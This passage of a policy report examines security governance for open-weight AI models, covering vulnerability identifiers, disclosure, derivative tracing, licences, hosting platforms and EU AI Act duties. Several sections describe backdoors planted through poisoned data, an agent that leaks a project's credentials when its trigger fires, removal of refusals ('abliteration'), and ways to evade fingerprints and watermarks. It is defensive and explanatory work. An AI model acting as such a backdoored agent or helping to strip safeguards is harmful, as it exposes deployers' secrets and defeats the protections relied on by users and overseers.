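Other rules probably exclude many model flaws. Authorities should generally not count bypasses of "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation techniques as vulnerabilities. Refusal training seems to fit that description, though the rule does not mention models. A product modified to be malicious may count as a vulnerability, which could cover a backdoored model. General-purpose malicious code does not count, so a model file built to be malicious from the start probably would not qualify.

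In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues that model weights should almost never receive CVE identifiers. It reasons that these identifiers exist to track specific faults that someone can fix, whereas jailbreaks and memorisation affect language models in general, so an identifier for one model would give users nothing to act on. NVIDIA attributes the danger of pickle files to the software that loads them. Its one possible exception is a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, because the compromised weights are a specific file that people can track.

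NVIDIA's argument is convincing for a general weakness but less so for a flaw in version 1.0 that version 1.1 repairs, because an identifier would give people with the old file a reason to replace it. NVIDIA would rather have the surrounding application control access and detect malicious requests, but a deployer has to learn about the flaw to do that.

The CVE Program's AI working group surveyed members on when to assign identifiers, a question the program had not settled, and the results were "surprisingly mixed", according to program notes (CVE Program, 2025). The group has since drafted a playbook covering unsafe file loading and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). According to minutes of the CVE Board, it emphasised that most problems arise in applications that use models. The CVE list does include some attacks on learned behaviour, since Maugeri (2025),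 in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, uses "adversarial AI" as one of three categories for sorting entries from 2021 to 2025.

| Flaw | Repair | Test for it | CVE identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | Clean file in a safe format | Scan the file, though scanners miss some | For faulty loading software; possibly for a legitimate model that someone altered |
| Faulty serving software | Ordinary update | Usually exact | Yes |
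| Refusal failure | More training, with partial success | Gives only a failure rate | Usually not |
| Backdoor | Return to a clean version, or retrain | Easy with the trigger, very hard without it | Possible |
| Leaked training data | Retrain without the data | Works for a known passage | Unclear; NVIDIA says no |

Derivatives also make it unclear how many CVE identifiers a flaw needs. Under the CVE rules, products that share the same vulnerable code share one identifier, but an authority that is unsure whether they share it should issue separate ones. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a flaw in a base model with 1,000 derivatives might need one identifier or 1,001.

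Other CVE Board minutes describe a pilot that would let a supplier such as Microsoft add its own status to the existing record for a component it uses, such as the file-transfer tool curl. A similar arrangement might work better for models, letting the maker of a derivative mark that model as affected or fixed on the base model's record.

The CVE system has little spare capacity for handling flaws in downloaded models. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that GitHub, one of more than 530 numbering authorities, had published over 7,000 identifiers by August. SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026) reports that in April the US standards agency NIST, whose database adds analysis to CVE records, stopped trying to analyse every record fully. Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) said that AI-assisted discovery was adding work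 at every stage. The program's newest scheme for AI companies, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, deals with flaws their models find in other people's software.

### Whether to publish the details

HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* cites research showing that neither disclosing everything about a flaw immediately nor keeping it secret forever is best for society. Coordinated disclosure is a workable compromise for flaws in ordinary software because the published details can be used against fewer machines as users update.

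After a flaw in a downloaded model is published, some copies may never be updated, and attackers can keep using the published details against them. For software with automatic updates, by contrast, the share of vulnerable copies falls towards zero. Keeping a flaw secret also has risks, because deployers cannot block an attack they have never heard of, and somebody else may find the flaw independently.

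This dilemma is much more serious when the details of a flaw let one person attack another person's system, for instance by making a company's assistant reveal customer records. Someone who wants a private copy to help with a crime gains little from a published jailbreak, because they could fine-tune the refusals away. Developers should therefore be more willing to publish ordinary jailbreaks than backdoor triggers, at least for models whose refusals are already easy to remove.

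People also stop using old models, which reduces the harm from their flaws over time even if nobody fixes them. But a model built into a product can stay there for years after enthusiasts have switched to newer ones.

### Options short of full publication

A developer can privately warn the largest deployers before anyone else. This protects many users quickly, but a leak becomes more likely as the list grows. If 100 companies each have a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them keep it is only 37%. Early warning also favours large companies over small ones the developer doesn't know about.

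The developer can also publish a test for a flaw without publishing the attack that exploits it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of failures in systems built on language models, is an example of this approach. Its researchers make the test procedure, scoring rules and sanitised prompts public, but share full transcripts only with affected providers and peer reviewers. They can also supply a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the restricted files, so an auditor can later confirm that nobody has changed the files. A model developer could go further and run the secret prompts on a deployer's model, then report only the failure rate.

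For a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, the developer could publish a hash of the phrase, a code that is easy to compute from the phrase but hard to reverse. Deployers could then hash the phrases in incoming requests and block any match. An attacker could still discover a short trigger by hashing millions of guesses, and the check would miss slightly reworded versions of the phrase that also activate the backdoor.

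A corrected version helps only the people who install it, so the developer has to give them a reason to do so. *Building Trust* lists silent fixes among the field's problems. A silent fix may not hide the flaw for long, since anyone with both versions can send them the same prompts and study where the answers differ.

An external filter is often the quickest fix because a deployer can put the same filter in front of the original model or a derivative without retraining either. A company protecting its own service has no reason to switch the filter off, but attackers can study a published filter and look for inputs it misses, so it is mainly a temporary measure.

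When a flaw exposes deployers, it probably makes sense to provide a filter and send private warnings first, then release a corrected version with a public notice and a safe test. Access to the full attack can stay restricted for much longer than it would for ordinary software.

### FLARE-AI and the problem of where to report

All of this assumes that the report reaches someone who can act on it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Eight of the 12 coordinated with other organisations, nine allowed public disclosure and three accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's security form had seven fields and MITRE's had 53. Most systems asked only for the model's name, although developers said they also needed the version and how the reporter had accessed it. The survey found little evidence that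 developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face and CERT/CC. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found.

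On the resulting open-source form, reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw does involve such material, the form directs them to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because merely possessing the evidence may be illegal. Later questions depend on the earlier answers. Only six fields are compulsory, but a detailed report can use up to 30.

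The form then produces a machine-readable report. The reporter can keep it or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators in one submission. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw, and by default keeps no copy.

The form could save someone who finds a flaw in a base model a good deal of work, because a single report could reach the original developer, the hosting platform and a coordinator, and state the model version in a standard way. The form also accepts flaws of every kind, including breaches of an implicit policy, so a developer could not exclude a report by writing a vague model card.

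FLARE-AI does much less for derivatives, because it can send a report only to recipients it knows about and has no register of who has fine-tuned a given model. Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work. They also acknowledge that small developers may find it harder to connect their systems to machine-readable reports. This matters for derivatives because many come from individuals or small teams. The researchers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

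### Coordinating many parties

Software has a version of this problem, because one flawed library may sit inside hundreds of products. Householder's Vultron protocol, which he developed at CERT/CC, is a set of rules for disclosure among many parties. Each participant tracks three things:

- the report, from its arrival to its closure
- the embargo, which participants can propose, accept, revise or end
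- the state of the case, meaning whether the vendor knows, a fix is ready, the fix is in place, the public knows, an exploit is public and attacks have begun

Participants can be at different stages of handling the same flaw. The original developer of a model might have a fix ready while a hosted service has already installed it and the maker of a medical derivative has not yet heard of the flaw. Tracking each party separately would keep the developer from assuming that its own fix resolves the flaw everywhere, and would help everyone see which systems would be exposed if the flaw were published early.

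Vultron organises the participants in a case but cannot find missing ones, and nobody has to join an embargo or stay in it. CERT/CC's *The Vultron Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Protocol* describes it as a research project that is "not yet ready for production use".

Subscriptions could help flaw reports reach the people who use or modify a model. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) draw on earlier work by Longpre and others to recommend coordination centres that label each report and send it to anyone subscribed to that label. In their example, Meta subscribes to "Llama 3.3", and a government agency subscribes to reports with cybersecurity impacts. People who fine-tune Llama 3.3 could subscribe too, so the developer would no longer need to compile a list of them.

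However, an attacker could also subscribe, so a centre would have to vet the people who receive details under embargo and send everyone else a less detailed notice. The notices would still not reach abandoned derivatives, because subscriptions depend on modifiers knowing which base model they used and caring enough to sign up.

### An invented example with 1,000 derivatives

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that people have published 1,000 derivatives of a base model. A researcher finds a phrase that makes the model reveal the confidential instructions a company has given it, and the flaw survives fine-tuning in 900 of the derivatives. The developer releases a fixed version and announces it. Of the 900, 540 have no active maintainer and will never change. Maintainers of the other 360 adopt the fix voluntarily, updating 10% of those still flawed each month.

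After t months, the number of derivatives still vulnerable is

V(t) = 540 + 360 × 0.9ᵗ.

The table also shows what would happen if maintainers adopted the fix twice as fast.

| Months after the fix | Vulnerable at 10% a month | Vulnerable at 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 3 | 802 | 724 |
| 6 | 731 | 634 |
| 12 | 642 | 565 |
| 24 | 569 | 542 |

Doubling the adoption rate removes 77 more vulnerable derivatives in the first year. If hosting platforms took down half of the abandoned ones, 270 fewer would be available to download, but people who already had them would still have their copies.

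Counting vulnerable derivatives can also mislead. If 20 well-maintained derivatives handle 80% of the requests made to all 900, privately warning the 20 teams that maintain them could protect 80% of use before publication, even though the count would fall only to 880. This is the best argument for telling large deployers first. Users of the other 880 would still be at risk once the details were published.

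A rate of 10% a month may be optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues found that only a sixth of the sentiment model's derivatives had adopted the safer file format, even though switching needed no retraining.

### What a developer's disclosure policy should contain

No single proposal covers everything an open-weight developer needs, but several can be combined:

- A public route for reports and a statement of what counts as a flaw. The CVE Program lists a description of how reports come in among the common elements of a disclosure policy, and Cattell and colleagues would judge reports against the model's stated intent and scope.
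- A form that asks for the exact model, version and means of access, as Longpre and colleagues recommend. For downloaded weights, it should also ask about fine-tuning, quantization and serving software.
- Response times, an embargo period and a coordinated publication date, all of which the CVE Program also lists. The embargo should have a fixed end, because waiting for every derivative could take forever.
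- Legal protection for good-faith testers, which both Longpre and colleagues and Majumdar and colleagues support.
- Notices that people can subscribe to by model name, as Majumdar and colleagues propose.
- Separate public and restricted versions of the evidence, following *Unvalidated Trust*.
- Open announcement of fixes, and tests that check whether an old flaw has returned. *Building Trust* identifies silent fixes as a problem and includes such tests in the work of handling a report.
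- An identifier where the rules allow one, even without a fix, and an advisory on a public page that requires no login. The CVE Program asks this of its numbering authorities.
- Separate instructions for material that is illegal to possess, as in FLARE-AI.

The developer should also state how long it will keep fixing each version and whether it will test popular derivatives. The CVE Program has a label, "unsupported-when-assigned", for flaws in products that no longer receive fixes. Most downloaded models will eventually stop receiving fixes, and a hospital choosing a model needs to know when its support will end.

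## Tracing modified copies: platforms, licences and checks by users

A developer can warn the users of a derivative only if somebody knows the derivative exists. Hosting platforms list many derivatives, and researchers have methods for recognising some undeclared ones, but neither the listings nor these methods help trace copies that people keep to themselves.

### What outsiders can see

Anyone can look up how often people have downloaded a model from Hugging Face, which public models name it as their base, and what those models' makers wrote on the model cards. Xu, Ye and colleagues (*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, 2026) used public records of this kind to map 2,142,823 model repositories as of October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and another made from it.

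Download counts are a poor measure of how widely a model is used. An automated system may download the same model every night, while a company may download it once and copy it to a thousand machines. The counts also do not show who has the model or what they do with it.

A derivative that its owner never uploads leaves no public record. Outsiders can still query it if the owner offers it through a website or an API, which is enough for some tests of ancestry, but they can't test a model that runs only on a private machine. People who mean to misuse a model have good reason to keep it private, so public records probably cover hobbyists and companies better than criminals.

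### Fingerprints planted before release

Comparing weights, the obvious way to test whether one model comes from another, is not always reliable. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) compared Llama 2 7B with 14 other models, 11 of them derivatives. The average distance from Llama 2 ranged from 0.7 to 189 for the derivatives and from 115 to 145 for the unrelated models. Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2, was further from it than the unrelated models were.

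The researchers concluded that direct comparison is not feasible. That seems a little strong, since a cut-off of 100 would have sorted 13 of the 14 models correctly, though only three of them were unrelated. The more serious limitation is that the tester needs the suspect model's weights, which someone hiding the model's origin may withhold by offering it only through an API.

Alternatively, the developer can plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a fixed answer to a few secret prompts. In one study, researchers used ten prompts made of random-looking characters, with the Japanese word for hedgehog as the answer. Planting them in a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one chip. To test a suspect model later, the developer sends it a secret prompt and checks for the fixed answer. The method worked on 11 models, and the fingerprint survived later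 fine-tuning.

A planted fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, and anyone who discovers the secret prompt can block it or train the model to stop giving the expected answer. Each test also reveals the prompt to whoever runs the suspect service, so each prompt may work only once against a hostile operator. The method cannot help with models already released without a fingerprint. A developer could also falsely claim somebody else's model, and the researchers think preventing this might require a trusted third party.

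### Inferring ancestry from a model's answers

Other tests need no preparation, because a derivative's outputs tend to remain similar to its parent's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares the outputs of a suspect model and a possible parent, then checks whether they are more alike than those of unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives.

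Those rates would look worse in a search of a whole platform. Suppose half the pairs in a benchmark are related, the test finds 85% of them, and 92.5% of its matches are correct. It then wrongly matches about 7% of unrelated pairs. In a search of 10,000 models, of which 100 are derivatives, it would find 85 of the derivatives and produce about 680 false matches. The test is therefore more useful for checking a particular suspicion than for finding unknown derivatives.

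Even newer tests are vulnerable to evasion. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs full access to the original model but only ordinary text answers from the suspected copy. The test assumes that nobody has adapted the copy to detect the test questions, or to filter or change its answers to them. That assumption is reasonable if a company forgot to credit its base model, but not if someone is trying to hide the model's origin.

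Heavy modification can also hide a model's parent without any intent to deceive. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) tested a method called LineagePrint on image generators, using sets of 16 images from each model. The method traced lightly modified models and merges to the right base in 551 of 576 sets, but did so in only 1 of 360 sets for models heavily fine-tuned for a particular style. Across all the models, it still scored a related pair as closer than an unrelated pair about 92% of the time.

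Distillation leaves traces too, although the imitating model copies no weights. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes a method that searches a model's responses for the teacher model's habitual sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, verb. The researchers found signs of DeepSeek's R1 in two models distilled from it and in all 12 later models that other groups built from those two. They already knew the history of all 14, so the result shows that the traces persist in later models but not how often the method would identify a distilled model whose history is unknown.

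A match is much better evidence than a failure to match. If a suspect model answers a secret prompt correctly, its maker needs to explain why. A model that fails the test may be unrelated, or someone may have changed it enough to defeat the test. The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprints in criminal forensics, which are useful even though people can avoid leaving them. In its view, the main obstacle to adoption is building the methods into the platforms that distribute models.

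### Watermarks in what a model writes

A watermark is embedded in a model's output, so an investigator can check for it with only a piece of text, such as a fraudulent email. In one common design, a secret key selects a quarter of the possible next tokens at each step, and the model's probability of choosing one of them is slightly increased. A 200-token text without the watermark contains about 50 selected tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6. A text of the same length with 80 is almost five standard deviations above that average and very probably came from the watermarked model.

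A closed service can add the watermark as it picks each token. Someone running downloaded weights can skip that step, so the developer has to build the watermark into the weights. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether such watermarks last. They watermarked Llama 2 7B, modified it in various ways, and had each version write 100 texts of 200 tokens. They set the detector to flag 5% of unwatermarked texts by mistake, so a detection rate near 5% means the watermark is gone.

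The table gives detection rates for two kinds of watermark. One comes from training the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself, and the other from adding a secret pattern of small random changes to some of the weights.

| Change to the watermarked model | Trained in | Added to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Deleting half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
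| Equal merge with the unwatermarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Compression hardly affects the watermark because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text damages the watermark most, and someone can do this without knowing the watermark exists. The merging test is harsher than most real merges because outsiders would not normally have an unwatermarked original.

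Later designs do somewhat better. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed specifically to survive merging. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that its watermark lasted better than three earlier ones through 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on about 60 million tokens, although all of them weakened. Anyone able to do that much fine-tuning can probably still weaken a watermark considerably. Even a perfect watermark would identify only the model that wrote the email, not which of a popular model's many users generated it.

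### Whether use restrictions survive in derivatives

Some developers publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, such as surveillance. A fine-tuned copy inherits the original model's abilities, but it includes the licence terms only if its maker repeats them. Xu and colleagues measured how often makers do so.

The researchers began with 1,916 original models whose licences restricted use on ethical grounds, and followed the links to 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. At each step they counted the descendants that still publicly showed a restriction. They used a rule-based classifier to detect restrictions in the licences. When they compared its results with human judgements, 96% of the restrictions it reported were real, and it found 91% of those that existed.

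The share of descendants showing a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. It fell to about 59% of its previous value with each step (0.5^(1/1.31)), and to about a fifth of its original value after three. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all roughly followed this pattern.

Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could work out from public records which restrictions applied to a model. This was possible for 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The team defines the "governance horizon" as the first step at which the share drops below 20%, which here is the seventh. They chose the 20% threshold themselves, but a 10% threshold gives the same horizon and a 30% threshold gives six steps.

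PyPI, a large collection of Python software whose packages declare their dependencies in machine-readable form, provides a comparison. Restrictive licence terms there had a half-life of 6.74 steps, though a steady decline fitted the data poorly. The contrast suggests that open sharing alone does not make restrictions disappear so quickly.

These figures describe labels, which don't show whether a derivative's owner acts responsibly. Many popular models also have no use restrictions that a derivative could omit. Among the top 500 models that *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined, 61.4% had permissive open-source licences and 17.8% had custom licences with a built-in use policy.

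Licence restrictions are lost even more often when a model is built into an application. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) found that licences written specifically for AI models were kept in only 4.2% of these cases. The programming model StarCoder has such a licence, and 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence had dropped its terms. The study covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and the researchers don't know whether the developers of these models are more careful than others.

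Platforms could fix some of the loss. Xu and colleagues simulated two possible rules. Copying a parent model's licence to any derivative that lacks one helped only if the platform did so almost everywhere, because many family trees start with an unlicensed model. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence worked even with moderate enforcement.

### What a licence can do about an anonymous modifier

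A licence works on people who can be found and have something to lose. A company that builds a product on a restricted model has lawyers who read the terms, and the developer can threaten to sue. A licence also gives the developer grounds to ask a hosting platform to remove a derivative.

The licence does very little against someone who modifies a model under a pseudonym. The developer cannot name the person in a complaint, and the person may live in a country whose courts would ignore it. An ancestry test can show which model the derivative came from, but not who changed it. Breaking the terms does not stop the weights from running. Jewitt and colleagues tell rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". A developer that needs real control has to check people before they get the weights.

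### Hosting platforms as a control point

A platform can act against an anonymous uploader because it controls the page, whoever made the model. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a November article in Transformer, examined how Hugging Face uses that power. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which all mean that someone has removed the safeguards. ("Abliteration" is the popular name for refusal ablation.) WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counts over 6,000 abliterated models alone, compared with about 600 in 2024.

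The count only roughly measures supply. It misses stripped models that lack those tags, and it may include many small, old or repackaged ones that add little danger.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will help with all of these, but its maker may not have designed it for them. In early October, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader, Audnai, still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, which refused 7.5% of harmful requests in Audnai's own tests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other people's models that were openly advertised for hacking also stayed up, including a GLM-5.3 derivative whose makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging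 Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

A rule based on stated purpose is easy to evade, since an uploader can delete the word "offensive" and publish the same weights. A rule against all stripped models would be clearer but would also affect legitimate users. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Stokel-Walker's article. Security expert Alan Woodward thinks free distribution carries obvious risks but accepts that such models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, does not think the benefits outweigh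 the risks.

Researchers who study refusals can usually strip them from a small model themselves, and so can competent criminals. Removing stripped models from a platform mostly affects people who lack the skill or hardware to make their own, such as small security teams and petty criminals. Removal should therefore matter most for the largest models, which few people can modify. A platform could concentrate on removing stripped versions of those models while giving verified researchers access to them. Verification would require more than having users click to accept conditions.

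Models removed from one platform can also reappear on another. When the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, it gave uploaders a short period before the removal. Users organised on Discord to save the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found them (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more generally that closing access moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. The Civitai case supports only part of this, because the models moved to a larger and more visible site. It also shows that advance notice gives people time to make copies, and that a ban by one platform achieves little unless others adopt it.

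Platforms could also do more to trace models, because they hold the weights of everything people upload. They could run ancestry tests that outsiders cannot, then add a missing parent or correct a false one on the model's page, which would help warnings about a base model reach the users of its derivatives. Stokel-Walker reports that the chipmaker Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, so commercial interests may complicate any stricter policy.

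### What an organisation running a model must do for itself

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) summarises its main warning, that these companies may have to supply the controls that a provider would otherwise handle. Most of the advice is sound, though both vendors gain if companies conclude that open-weight models are safe with the right products around them. Microsoft sells cloud and security services, and NVIDIA sells the chips.

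A hospital that wants to fine-tune a downloaded model to summarise patient records should first establish where the file came from. A developer can sign a model cryptographically, which lets anyone check that the file is exactly the one the developer published. Changing a single weight makes the check fail. Under the guidance, an organisation should record the file's integrity as an open risk if there is no signature. A signature identifies the publisher but does not show that the model is safe. It also doesn't cover a smaller version quantized by a third party, so the hospital should quantize the original itself if it can.

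The hospital should then scan the files for malicious code. Hugging Face shows users the results of such scans before they download a model, according to the Australian eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face* guide. These scans do not find behaviour hidden in the weights. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a small open model using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the researchers ran the model in a coding agent and triggered the backdoor, the model handed over the project's credentials. Markovic quotes the researchers as saying that if a company had such a model, "almost nothing you run today would notice". The guidance therefore puts checking a model's origin ahead of testing its behaviour.

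The hospital should still repeat the safety tests on the version it will use, since its own fine-tuning may have weakened the safeguards. According to the guidance, a modified model can lose some of its protection and still do its job well, so good summaries are not evidence that the safeguards work.

Filters on inputs and outputs replace some of the protection a closed service would provide. Limits on the model's permissions are probably more valuable, because they work even if every test has missed a problem. A model that can read only one patient's record at a time and cannot send anything outside the hospital can do much less damage than one with access to the whole database and the internet. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor could not have leaked the credentials if the agent had been unable to read them.

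Finally, someone at the hospital has to watch for notices of newly found flaws. That person needs a record of the exact base model and version, because a warning about the base model may not mention modified copies of it. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), adds that organisations hosting their own models may have no provider to cover their losses from harmful outputs, and recommends human review and documentation.

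### The limits of monitoring

Even a careful organisation can monitor only its own copy of a model. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST in March 2026, covers AI systems in general and draws on three practitioner workshops and a literature review. Practitioners at the workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor, so the methods are unsettled even for companies with full control of a system.

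Two of the difficulties it identifies are worse for open weights. First, logs are often scattered across several systems, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. When a hospital, a software supplier and a cloud company each hold part of the record of one incident, none of them may recognise it as an incident. Second, the wider effects of a widely used model are hard to track. The developer of a closed model can at least search its own logs for a pattern across millions of conversations. With an open-weight model, a thousand organisations might each see one odd answer, and nobody will find the pattern unless they report those answers to somebody who compares them.

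## Legal duties of developers, modifiers and users

Scattered records also make it hard to say who should be held responsible for harm. In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a model's weights. A software company fine-tunes the model on product manuals and unknowingly weakens its safety training. A chain of hardware shops then uses the fine-tuned model to advise customers on its website. The model tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that produce a toxic gas, and the gas injures her lungs.

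Regulation sets out what each company had to do beforehand, and liability law determines who must compensate the customer. The European Union has the most detailed regulation of published weights. The United States relies mostly on voluntary commitments and state laws, and China has added non-binding guidance to its binding rules for AI services.

### What the EU requires of the developer

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and offers it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give its interpretation of those duties, which apply to foreign developers and to free models. When a developer uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face, the developer, not the site, is the provider.

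Every provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but their developers still owe the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption has three conditions:

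- The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Research-only terms fail this test, and so do limits based on the number of users. Meta's Llama licences, which require very large companies to ask for separate permission, would therefore fail.
- The developer must not charge for the model, whether in money or by collecting personal data that it does not need for security.
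- The weights must be public, along with information about the model's architecture and use.

The Commission does not require developers to publish training data, so many open-weight models can count as open-source for this purpose. It also accepts proportionate licence terms that restrict dangerous uses, and identity checks before download if they do not discriminate unfairly. A developer could therefore screen who downloads a model and still qualify as open-source.

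An open-source model loses its exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The provider must then meet the duties from which it was exempt, and must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

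Training compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips ran at 40% of their standard 16-bit speed. By that estimate the model falls below the compute threshold, although OpenAI considered it capable enough to need a worst-case evaluation.

### Duties that assume the developer still has control

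Several of the duties for systemic-risk models are much easier to meet for a service than for a download.

| Duty or order | What it assumes | What an open-weight developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | The developer has the model | Test it fully before release, including modified versions |
| Reduce risks throughout the model's life | The developer can change the model in use | Act before release, then offer new versions |
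| Track and report serious incidents | The developer can learn how people use the model | Report what others tell it |
| Protect the weights from theft | The weights are secret | Protect them until publication |
| Recall the model | The developer can reach the copies | Remove its own download page and ask others to do the same |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) addresses part of this problem. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with EU law. Its duty to protect a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the Code acknowledges the difficulty of monitoring and stresses safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

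Incident reporting is harder to adapt. The Commission counts an incident as serious if the model "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including death and serious injury to health. Under the Code, signatories must make a first report of a death within ten days of learning that their model was involved, and of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. In the hardware-shop case, the developer may never learn that anyone was hurt. Developers also have an incentive to be hard to contact, because they will then have fewer incidents to report. The Commission could reduce this incentive by treating a working route for outside reports as part of the duty to track incidents.

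Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Open weights make evaluation easier because the Commission can download the model without waiting for access, but they make a recall much weaker because the order binds only the provider.

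### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Commission's basic test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it uses the computing power spent on the change. A modifier becomes the provider of the new model if

C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original training).

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning takes more computation on a larger model.

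Removing safeguards can take far less computation than the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so a modifier would need nearly 1.3 × 10²⁵ to become a provider. Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the 51 harmful examples that Dombrowski and colleagues used on this model averaged 500 tokens, and they went through the set ten times (both figures are guesses), the fine-tuning took 6 × 405 billion × 255,000 operations. That is about 6 × 10¹⁷, or roughly one twenty-millionth of the threshold.

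The compute test therefore misses people who make a model dangerous with little additional training. It is unclear whether the Commission could still pursue them. The Guidelines call the threshold "indicative", so the Commission could argue that removing a model's refusals significantly changes the systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third threshold. The Guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

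A high threshold is practical because no regulator could supervise the makers of a million derivatives. The Commission's other reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications and should allow for them. If so, a developer who tests only the released version of a systemic-risk model has probably not done enough.

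A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

In the hardware-shop case, the software company almost certainly stays below the threshold. It may still have duties as the supplier of the assistant, but for a shop adviser these are light and mostly involve telling customers they are talking to a machine. So quite possibly nobody had a duty under the AI Act to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, even though repeating them was the step most likely to have prevented the injury.

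Responsibility can also move by contract. A foreign developer can clearly exclude the EU market from its release. If a software company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, however little it changed the model. The developer can therefore easily avoid the provider's duties, which fall instead on a company that may know very little about how the model was trained.

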